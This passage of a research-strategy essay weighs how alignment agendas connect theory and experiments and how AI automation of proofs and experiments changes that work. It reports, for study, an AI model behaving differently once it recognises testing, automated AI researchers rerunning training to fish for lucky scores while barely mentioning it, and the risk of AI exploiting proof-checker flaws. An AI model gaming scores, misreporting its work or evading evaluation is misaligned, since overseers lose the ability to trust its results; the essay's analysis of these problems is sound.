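In other agendas, the theoretical questions change much more slowly. Debate theorists have been working on obfuscated arguments since 2020, and developmental interpretability researchers have been asking since 2023 whether SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner. Experimenters in those agendas have had years to catch up with the theory.

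A small core cannot read much. The Alignment Research Center lists five full-time researchers, and Arb's review organises about 800 links. If each link took two hours to read, the five would need eight 40-hour weeks to get through the list between them. They don't need to read everything, but they do need to find what is relevant. Arb Research filed the paper by Johnston and colleagues under methods that treat a model as a black box, although its detectors look inside the model.

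Still, ARC seems short of both useful feedback and time to read it. When one reader wrote a long critique of Hilton's overview, Hilton replied that outside feedback of such quality was very rare. When a model at OpenAI refuted one of ARC's conjectures in 2026, ARC changed its priorities. The result influenced ARC because it answered a question that ARC had written down precisely.

Even if everything in the argument is true, it shows only that feedback will be rare. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all experiments address a question that still matters when they finish, that the theorists read a quarter of those, and that one in five of the results they read could change their plans. Then one experiment in 40 could change their plans (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.025). That is wasteful, but 200 experiments could still produce about five changes. Drift is worse, because no possible result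 would change the theorists' plans.

The anomaly detection experiments drifted because there was no precise conjecture, which left the question too vague for any experiment to answer. Matolcsi had doubted that anyone could separate dangerous anomalies from harmless surprises. Keeping EleutherAI better informed would not have helped much, because ARC had nothing more exact to tell it. The question may not stay vague, since *MAD Agenda*, a post by a researcher outside ARC, aims to propose conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress.

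### Experiments that do not need a theory

An experiment can be worth doing even if it never informs the theory it started from. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued this about physics in *Experiment*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* explains that scientists may study a phenomenon just because it looks interesting, and thereby provide evidence for a theory nobody has thought of yet. Hacking's 1990 *Review of How Experiments End* also discusses the independence of instruments, many of which may remain in use after a big change in people's beliefs about the world.

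Induction heads, which researchers found by reverse-engineering small transformers, are a good example from interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers. The discovery later gave theorists a known circuit on which to check susceptibilities.

The local learning coefficient could become an instrument of the kind Hacking described, useful for finding structure even if SGD does not behave like a Bayesian learner.

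The comparison with physics is limited because physicists can usually wait for a theory. A physics experiment still contributes to physics if its theory arrives thirty years later, but an alignment experiment doesn't help alignment if people build very powerful AI before its theory arrives.

Sometimes it is the theory that has drifted from the evidence. The critic whom Hilton thanked thought that ARC had built an ambitious plan on the undefended assumption that networks are best explained by working out which of their parts can be treated as independent. The critic wanted far more experiments on which independence assumptions work in practice. ARC had not offered a guess, for example, about which ones would account for the random-looking texture of a cat's fur in an image model.

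Hilton acknowledged that his reply did not fully answer the critic, and said that ARC had focused too much on the formal properties an estimator should have. But ARC was already moving away from that work, so the exchange is only weak evidence that criticism changed ARC's research direction.

Hilton defended ARC's mathematical approach partly by pointing out that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks in terms people can understand, had rarely beaten simple baselines on practical tasks. A team at Google DeepMind was also disappointed with the field's progress but drew nearly the opposite lesson.

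### DeepMind's pragmatic vision

In 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) wrote that their projects would now aim for a practical goal on the way to safe AGI and measure progress with a "proxy task" that researchers can attempt on today's models. They would choose a task only if success would make them believe they were closer to the goal. This is much like the test for drift, except that the result has to bear on a practical goal instead of a theory.

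Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite the field's great effort to develop them.

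Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features. The team made this rewriting more accurate but could not say what a given level of accuracy was useful for. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data. They mostly did not, and the team made this research a lower priority. The work had no theoretical core to drift from, but it still went wrong because the researchers were improving a measure they did not know how to interpret.

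A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and imagined Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Nanda and colleagues allow research driven by curiosity, but aim to spend only about two weeks on it before looking for a proxy task. Two weeks is long enough to notice something odd in a model, but probably not to develop a theory like Watanabe's.

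A proxy task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", but misses real deception.

Christiano worries instead that the methods that work on today's models may all stop working at about the same time. In *Returning to ARC* he wrote that he would not bet that the failures will suggest how to fix them. Research on debate is a counterexample, since the discovery of obfuscated arguments gave theorists the problem they have worked on ever since. Christiano still thinks most alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods like the ones ARC is looking for.

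### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Theory and experiments can develop independently without harm if both still lead to discoveries. The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to judge this with his methodology of research programmes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes it as a radical revision of Karl Popper's criterion for telling science from non-science. Lakatos accepted that scientists protect a programme's central ideas by adjusting the assumptions around them, but in *Science as Successful Prediction* he required each new version of a theory to lead to the discovery of facts that the old version did not predict. A programme is progressive if its changes do this and degenerating if they only adjust to its failures.

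Developmental interpretability has taken both progressive and degenerating steps. Timaeus's retreat from "phase transitions" to "developmental stages" was degenerating on its own, because it predicted nothing new. The nested-brackets experiment was progressive, despite one wrong prediction about the LLC, because the theory correctly predicted which rule the new data would favour.

Debate theorists have made new predictions, but experimenters have not tested the most important ones, which concern the stability of arguments. ARC's theory of random networks has had more success, since the shift to sampling in the contest's deepest networks fits Wu and colleagues' conjecture about depth.

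ARC's work on anomaly detection gave experimenters no comparable prediction about trained models. EleutherAI tested its detectors on a second model it had set aside, found that they did not transfer well, published the failure and moved on. That result is still useful to anyone planning to rely on similar detectors, whether or not ARC's theory succeeds.

The drift between the two groups was mostly harmless to the experimenters. It becomes a fault when people fund or defend experiments as advancing a theory that no result from them could advance. Theorists are at fault if they keep their question too vague to test while counting other people's experiments as progress on it. ARC did not do this. Winer said plainly that nobody had provided serious evidence for anomaly detection.

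Lakatos's standard does not determine when a funder should stop funding a programme, because a degenerating programme may recover. Somebody still has to set a deadline, as Christiano partly did with his forecast for ARC.

### Remedies

The best-supported practice is to state in advance which result would change the theory. DeepMind's team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after its prediction about classifiers failed, and ARC dropped a line of work after a counterexample disproved its conjecture. Both teams had stated their expectations clearly enough to find out that they were wrong.

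Christiano's backdoor game shows that theorists who name a decisive experiment should also find someone willing to run it. He named a result that would change his mind if defenders won, but did not say what ARC should conclude if they kept losing. ARC then studied a formal version of the problem, while EleutherAI's experiments could not produce the result he had named because they had no attacker.

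It also helps if some people work on both theory and experiments. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) first empirical paper, on rare outputs of small language models, came from its own researchers. Hilton included the results in his 2024 overview and presented them with the theory in his 2025 talk. The overview did not mention EleutherAI's experiments, but it covered only ARC's own publications, so the omission proves little. Debate provides better evidence, because the people who discovered obfuscated arguments were both running the debates and redesigning the rules. The drawback is that theorists who run experiments have less time for theory, and the core may have only five people.

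Sharing an office is a weaker remedy. ARC works in Constellation, a building in Berkeley that it shares with some 15 to 20 other safety organisations. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* reports that this arrangement seemed to help ideas spread. But that is one visitor's impression after two weeks, and nobody has compared groups that share an office with groups that do not.

Visits probably help more, because ARC can give its current problems directly to people who might otherwise work on old ones. Its usual hiring process starts with a ten-week stay, so even visitors who don't get a job learn what ARC wants to find out.

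Finally, researchers can announce that they have dropped a question. EleutherAI did this for anomaly detection, adding that it might return to the problem with a compelling and substantially new approach. ARC took longer. Hilton had recommended the idea in October 2024, and until Winer's post of June 2026, readers had to infer ARC's current view from its change of subject.

Such announcements should distinguish between questions researchers have abandoned and those they have postponed. Christiano still expects ARC to need something like anomaly detection for the hardest cases, such as an AI takeover so well hidden that no investigation would reveal it. There is no evidence yet on how much these announcements change what outsiders work on, but they take little time to write, whereas EleutherAI's experiments went on for more than a year.

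## Which work stays serial when AI does the research

The theorists in an agenda's core repeatedly choose definitions, pose a conjecture, prove or refute it, and understand the result well enough to decide what to do next. Each step has to wait for the one before, so the sequence stays serial even if AI carries it out. AI still saves time when it does a step faster, and in 2026 it sped up proving and refuting conjectures far more than the other three steps.

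### Proving and refuting

The best example from an alignment agenda is the refutation of ARC's conjecture that some mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than random sampling. Hilton and colleagues had worked on the conjecture for about six months and found such estimators for random logic puzzles, for contractions of random tensors (sums of products of entries from random tables of numbers) and for chains of linear operations. In a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, the OpenAI model refuted the general claim with a function that passes each input through a long series of random lookup tables.

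The matching sampling principle and the estimators held up, but ARC lost some confidence in building estimators by identifying independent contributions to the answer.

That same autumn, AI models settled much more famous problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described 372 results that OpenAI had released the day before, including a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for many optimisation problems can find even slightly better approximate answers than a standard method does.

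In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The original version, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, is that the number of primes up to *n* differs by at most roughly √*n* from what one would expect if each number *x* were prime with probability 1/ln *x*.

Researchers have started to plan around this change. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. ARC concluded that it should have put less effort into its own conjecture, even given what it knew at the time.

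### Absorbing the results

The program Lean can check a formal proof without anyone understanding it. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of the 372 proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years but found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one central component of the proof achieves, it had to combine claims from all over the paper.

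The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take about 200 days. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson expected that mathematicians would probably need years to explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves.

How much understanding a result delays an alignment agenda depends on what the theorists need the result for. Once ARC had ruled out a loophole in its conjecture, it published GPT-6 Astra's short summary of the counterexample instead of writing a proper explanation, because the result mostly closed that line of research. The same model could readily reproduce a counterexample from the summary. ARC would need longer to understand a proof it wanted to build on, since its next definition might depend on why the theorem is true.

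AI can help with this step, as it helped Moshkovitz, but there is less evidence that the step has become faster overall. If models produce proofs faster than people can learn from them, theorists have to choose which to study.

### Definitions and conjectures

People posed the Riemann hypothesis, the Unique Games Conjecture and ARC's conjecture before any model worked on them, so these successes don't show that AI can choose the right question. The models did invent new concepts, but they did so to solve problems that people had already stated. For example, Moshkovitz described the Unique Games proof as using a completely new kind of code, built by a strange recursive construction.

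In June 2026, the founders of Resolution thought models did not yet match the best researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They also suggested that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. ARC, for example, has no formal definition of "mechanistic". A model could refute a precise conjecture about estimators, but ARC still has to decide which estimators count as mechanistic.

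Under Amdahl's law, the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Suppose proving and refuting take half of a core's time. If AI made them instantaneous and changed nothing else, the core would work twice as fast, and a 25-year chain in Soares's model would still take 12.5 years. The gain would be smaller if AI proofs also took longer to absorb than human ones.

This calculation leaves out the time that theorists spend on false conjectures. If a model had refuted ARC's conjecture in the first week, ARC would have saved most of six months. Theorists could also write twenty versions of a conjecture and have models try to refute them all at once, which would make part of the serial work parallel. But they can do this only when their definitions are precise enough for a model to use. The core therefore remains serial, and theorists spend more of their time on definitions and understanding.

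### Experiments with a score to improve

Many of the supporting experiments involve tasks with a clear measure of success, and AI has made many of these tasks faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to speed up a training script, each using one of two randomly assigned AI models. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight.

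*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, is the most relevant study for alignment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner built teams of five AI researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, and gave each team one of ten failures to fix. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks.

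Other agents first surveyed the literature. Each of the five AI researchers then proposed a training method and described it in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the results. Another model checked the code for shortcuts such as training on test data. The AI researcher then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared the score with the other four. This went on for up to 48 hours.

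For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The AI researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that achieved 40 per cent of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the result on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen.

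Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in technical AI safety to spend up to eight hours developing methods. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for each participant.

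The comparison favours the AI researchers, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the best AI method was the highest scorer of roughly 150. All ten models trained with the winning methods became worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points, although each drop was within the margin of error.

The study also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the AI researchers chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so further human guidance apparently added little once people had decided what to measure. But the choice of measure mattered, because methods that AI researchers developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. The more modest title of one version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*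 (2026), describes the result better.

The same approach may work on larger models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score was 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The score came from an automated audit of the ten failures, so it does not measure how safe the two versions are in other respects.

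### Experiments that form a chain

Some experiments have to run one after another, as OpenAI's debates between people did. A researcher can shorten such a sequence by choosing more informative experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed its next experiment after seeing the result of the last, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments.

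The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need the computation of about four experiments to match what an expert achieves with ten of the same size. This is direct evidence that AI can shorten serial experimental work. However, Sherburn gave the models the problems, so the result doesn't show how well they would choose their own.

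Models have done worse when they had to invent a new method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to find a new method for training a language model that would outperform a strong existing method. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

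Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

The agents had a score to improve in this test too, so a clear measure is not enough. The starting points may explain much of the difference. Chen and colleagues chose small models with plenty of room to improve, and their AI researchers mostly adapted published methods. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposals followed the approach of one earlier paper. Epoch, by contrast, started from a strong baseline and asked for something new.

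Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models that appeared to have memorised details of the human paper. They still did not fully match its result, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports the opposite weakness. It gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help in six days but made no substantial progress on the questions. These results cover only one training method and two papers, and models are improving quickly, so they are a better guide to 2026 than to 2027.

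### Theory as a second filter

An automated researcher can also make a failed project look successful. In Epoch's test, both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those 39, the AI researcher was rerunning the same method to try to get a lucky result.

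Resolution argues that theory helps with this problem. It proposes building theories that explain experimental results, then testing their predictions in further experiments. Proofs and experiments catch different kinds of false progress, so a project that passes both checks deserves more trust. People could then supervise a larger number of automated projects at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten AI results is real progress, and that each filter passes every real result and a fifth of the false ones. After one filter, about 36 per cent of the remaining results are real. A second filter raises that share to about 74 per cent if its mistakes are independent of the first's, but leaves it unchanged if both filters pass the same false results.

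Proof checking has worked well as a filter so far. Aaronson noted in November that none of the AI results with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, while several without one had. He also warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit remaining flaws in Lean to prove something false, though he saw no sign that this had happened.

But Lean cannot check whether a theorem describes real neural networks. Resolution acknowledges that its theories will be toy versions of reality and that even a formal proof would benefit from another experiment. In Wang and Murfet's study of nested brackets, for instance, only the experiment could show that one of their predictions about the local learning coefficient was wrong.

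### Errors that nobody notices

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that filters will be enough. Two of its four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, later helped found Resolution, where Irving leads research. Resolution says it is not confident that automation will work in time and cites the paper, so the two positions overlap more than their titles suggest.

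Bowkis and colleagues divide research into "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, and "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what an experiment on today's models implies for a much more capable model is a fuzzy one. People's judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong, and an AI trained on that judgement will learn to make mistakes that people tend not to notice, even if it isn't trying to deceive them.

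AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers do not expect. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming (pursuing a hidden aim) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. As AI produces more research, reviewers will also have less time to check each piece.

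Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose that each of ten papers has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But suppose all ten share an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and all would be wrong if it were. Then the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 per cent. Copies of the same AI share weights and training data, so their errors are especially likely to be correlated.

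In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an aether, and abandoned the idea after new experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because they may discover their mistake only after somebody has deployed a misaligned AI. They also doubt that existing forms of debate would solve the problem, because those methods lack a good way to combine uncertain, correlated evidence.

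The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far theory can turn fuzzy tasks into crisp ones. ARC's experience supports both sides. The goal of matching random sampling gave its vague programme a measurable target, but its attempt to also formalise "mechanistic" failed, so people still have to judge what counts as mechanistic.

In a 2025 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, was most optimistic about automating research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs. Conceptual research is harder to automate, because often people can only check it by thinking about it. As a middle course, he suggested first using automated experimenters to test and improve the ways of checking everything else. The experiments would then help the theoretical core even when they don't answer its questions, but this takes time that may not be available.

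### How many AI researchers can work at once

Companies can run many copies of a capable model, but Trammell argues that this speeds up research only as far as the copies can do different, useful work. In his model, the amount of effective research is the smaller of two quantities:

min(research effort available, research effort that people can coordinate)

If the available tools can coordinate only 1,000 AI researchers on a problem, running 10,000 does not help. Better tools raise the limit, but developing them also takes research. If the limit rises as quickly as the number of AI researchers, progress can accelerate as economists' usual models predict. Otherwise, progress accelerates more slowly, or AI raises the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

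AI researchers have some advantages over the human researchers who, in Soares's view, did not "stack". New copies don't need years of training, and they can share code and experimental records immediately. In a test by Chen and colleagues on sycophancy, the AI researchers achieved 23.3 per cent of the possible improvement when they could read one another's results and 17.1 per cent when they could not. Each figure comes from a single run, so this is only weak evidence that sharing helps.

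Copies of an AI researcher also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than human ones, though they are much less varied today. Variety matters most in choosing the definitions for a theoretical core, because someone has to notice when the current framing is wrong.

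Separate groups can also duplicate each other's work. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, on 23 November 2026, and that OpenAI released its own later that day. Both showed that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix takes more than polynomially many operations. Anthropic's lower bound was e to the power of a multiple of (log *n*)^(4/3), and OpenAI's had the slightly smaller exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3. A second proof can contain new ideas, but this one added less to what mathematicians knew than the first did.

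### What would count as evidence

Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from a half-finished project whose outcome the agents do not know, and see whether they continue it as well as people did. Researchers could also test how well agents predict events that depend on one another, or have one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Good results would weaken the case that automated research will contain serious unnoticed errors.

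The hidden-error experiment could also test Resolution's argument about filters. If proofs and experiments each missed 20 per cent of the errors independently, only 4 per cent would get past both. If close to 20 per cent got past both, theory would be adding little protection. The hidden errors would have to include badly chosen definitions as well as faulty proof steps, because Lean already catches faulty proof steps.

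Resolution has named one sign of success, the ability to explore many research questions successfully in parallel. If it achieves this, it would try to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million. It also plans to publicise any obstacles it finds, but in its founding announcement it did not name a result that would make it give up on automation.

Trammell suggests measuring the limits on parallel research by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size agents start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. ARC's contest, in which most entrants relied on language models, resembled this experiment, but nobody controlled the number of agents. For a theoretical core, it would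 be more informative to have the agents propose definitions and conjectures, and to count how many of these the theorists still use a few months later.

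## Where to place new hires

The leaders of an agenda with money for one more person could hire a theorist, an experimenter or an engineer, or they could pay outsiders instead. To compare these options, we can define the value of a hire as the change in the agenda's chance of succeeding in time, plus whatever the person's work is worth on its own:

value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) · *V* + *W*

Here *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the chances of success without and with the hire, *V* is the value of success, and *W* is the value the work would have even if the agenda failed. *W* is high for a better deception test and close to zero for half a proof, so the case for hiring a theorist depends on the first term.

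Nobody has measured these quantities for an alignment agenda, so any worked example has to use invented numbers. Such examples can still show which facts the choice depends on.

### One more experimenter

Suppose that an experimenter writes six reports a year, and that each takes somebody in the core a day to read. A share *q* of the reports saves the core ten days, for instance by showing that a planned approach will fail. The core's net gain in days per year is

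6 · (10*q* − 1) = 60*q* − 6

so the hire speeds up the core only if *q* is above 1/10. At *q* = 0.2 the core gains six days a year, and at *q* = 0.05 it loses three.

*q* has to exceed the time it takes to read a report divided by the time that a useful one saves. If the experimenter writes summaries that take a quarter of a day to read, one useful report in 40 is enough. Rare large savings also lower the threshold. ARC spent about six months, or 115 working days, on a conjecture about beating random sampling that was later refuted. If one report in a hundred saved that much time, it would save more than it takes to read all hundred. An average over ordinary years may therefore understate experimenters' value to a core, although people could use this argument to excuse almost any amount of irrelevant work.

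Even saving six days a year would finish a five-year chain only 30 working days, or about six weeks, early. If there is a 10 per cent chance that very powerful AI arrives in that year, the chance that it arrives in those six weeks is a little over 1 per cent. If the theory has a one-in-five chance of being right, the hire adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the agenda's chance of success. The days saved also have to be on the agenda's longest chain, because saving them elsewhere only adds slack. Most experimenters are therefore worth hiring mainly for *W*.

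AI increases both the potential gain and the potential loss. If AI tools let the experimenter write 60 reports a year, the gain at *q* = 0.2 becomes 60 days and the loss at *q* = 0.05 becomes 30. Suppose a filter passes every useful report and a fifth of the rest. At *q* = 0.05, the theorists would then read about 14 reports, three of them useful, and gain about 16 days instead of losing 30.

AI has also lowered *W* for one kind of experiment. According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a shortage of human researchers' time was holding back work on problems such as deception, even where public benchmarks existed. The study's AI researchers did this work better than experienced people, for much less money. An organisation hiring an experimenter now should look for someone who is good at deciding what to measure.

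### Another theorist on the same chain

A second theorist cannot start on a step that depends on an unfinished one, but may be able to help finish the earlier step. Suppose the earlier step needs one idea, and each theorist has a one-in-twelve chance of finding it in any month. One theorist takes a year on average, and two working independently take a little over six months. A third saves about two more months and a fourth about one. If the step instead requires mathematics that takes anyone a year to learn, extra theorists save no time.

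This fits Soares's guess that one or two collaborators could double a leader's pace. But AI models now do much of the proving and refuting, so a second theorist adds most by choosing definitions well. Irving told 80,000 Hours that creativity with definitions is one mark of a world-class theorist, and that this skill might carry over from other fields to alignment. He thought progress would be fastest where the mathematics is shallow. Somebody might find, within six months or a year, a good way to model fast reasoning by rules of thumb, whereas a theory that took decades to build would come too late.

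A second person who can choose the core's next question also protects the agenda if the first becomes unavailable. Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, intending to focus mainly on its research for six months. The next month, he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he was also joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee. He was still head of ARC in November, but his case shows how many demands such people face. Suppose that a leader has a one-in-ten chance each year of becoming unavailable, and that this would delay the core by six months. A deputy who could take over immediately would save 11 or 12 days a year on average, about twice as much as the experimenter with *q* = 0.2.

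### A theorist on a different line

If three independent lines of research each have a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9³). The third line adds 8 percentage points, far more than the experimenter's quarter of a point. This comparison overstates the theorist's contribution, because 10 per cent is the chance that Christiano gives ARC, an organisation with years of work behind it, of reaching its most ambitious goals. One person starting a new line will usually have a much lower chance. But if an agenda has a single line with a 10 per cent chance, a second line with a chance of only 0.3 per cent would still add about as much as the experimenter.

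The gain shrinks if the lines tend to fail together. Suppose every line depends on the same assumption and fails if that assumption is false. In each row of the table, a single line still has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding overall.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each line's chance if it is true | Two lines | Three lines | Gain from the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (independent lines) | 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 8.1 points |
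| 50% | 20% | 18% | 24.4% | 6.4 points |
| 20% | 50% | 15% | 17.5% | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% | none |

All slow lines of research depend on having enough time. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reported that Christiano saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless something slowed AI development. If that happened, research that needs five years would fail whatever its subject. Christiano also thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. That is a reason to have several approaches, including some that could produce results quickly.

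At least two groups of theorists have recently started work outside debate, heuristic arguments and developmental interpretability. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen introduced five researchers, including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who will continue MIRI's attempt to build a theory of minds. Their projects cover how minds form concepts, what makes trust legitimate, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen thinks this work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and gives higher priority to slowing or stopping the race to build it.

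The second group, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), is an independent nonprofit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields. RESI wants to define safety goals precisely, find out which guarantees are possible, and check whether they still hold when people combine several systems. Its founders expect to refine their definitions while they design systems, since trying to build something can show which concept they need, and proving a goal impossible can force them to restate it. Debate theorists have worked in much the same way since they discovered obfuscated arguments, so RESI may share more assumptions with them than its separate staff and funding suggest.

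### Staff who free the core's time

In August 2026 ARC was advertising two jobs, neither for a researcher. A chief of staff would manage hiring, communication, fundraising and everything else except the direction of research. An automation lead would build better tools for using language models and obtain access to models and computing power. ARC planned to open its next round of hiring for researchers within a few months.

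The arithmetic supports this order. If a chief of staff takes over work that fills one day of a research leader's week, the core gains about 46 days in a 230-day working year. An experimenter would match that only if 87 per cent of the reports were useful. However, a second chief of staff would have much less work to take over.

The value of an automation engineer depends on how many people use the tools. If the tools save each of five researchers 5 per cent of their time, the total is about 58 working days a year. With 50 researchers it is 575. Resolution makes a similar argument for being large. AI companies may refuse to share their best models with outsiders who have not invested heavily in security, and a large organisation can spread that cost over many lines of research. But Irving expects strongly diminishing returns to spending on computing power within a single line of research.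 An engineer also helps less if progress on the core mostly depends on finding the right definition.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies on trial periods to hire researchers. It offers visiting posts throughout the year and sets a much higher bar for people who want a permanent job straight away. It prefers candidates with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and treats machine learning experience as a bonus. ARC also takes scholars from MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, mentor and scholar choose projects together, and most scholars work on several. If a mentor spends two hours a week with a visitor, a ten-week stay takes two and a half working days of the core's time, which is not much for finding out whether the visitor can work on problems that are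 hard to explain to outsiders.

### Turning theory into testable problems

A new hire who turns theoretical questions into precise, testable problems raises *q* for every experimenter. Suppose that 20 experimenters write 120 reports a year and that 5 per cent are useful. Reading them takes the core 120 days and saves it 60. If better problems raise the useful share to 15 per cent, the saving rises to 180 days, so the core goes from losing 60 days a year to gaining 60. Even if the new hire takes up 30 days of the theorists' time, the net benefit is 90 days. With two experimenters instead of 20, better problems save only 12 more days, fewer than the 30 the new hire takes up.

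The recent history of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests that work on concrete problems can also help the theory. Winer wrote for ARC that progress on the concrete problems raised by the matching sampling principle made the overall plan clearer, which led to more technical progress. This is one insider's account. ARC's own theorists found the principle, so the account does not show that ARC could have hired somebody to find it.

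Employers advertise for this skill under other job titles. Resolution's 2026 job advert, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, asks for people who can turn vague but important problems into projects and connect philosophical analysis to experiments. One such problem is working out which of the many senses of "honesty" a model has learned and which it should use. The advertised salaries range from $236,000 to $930,000.

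AI companies want similar people. Anthropic (2026) invited professors, technical founders and senior engineers to apply for a research residency of six weeks to six months, paid at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. It argued that, as models improve, research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing. But the residents will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, so they may not use those skills much at first.

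### Grants and prizes for outsiders

Prizes can attract many people for less than one employee's salary. The Alignment Research Center promised at least $100,000 for the later rounds of its estimation contest and eventually offered $150,000, less than the lowest salary in Resolution's advert.

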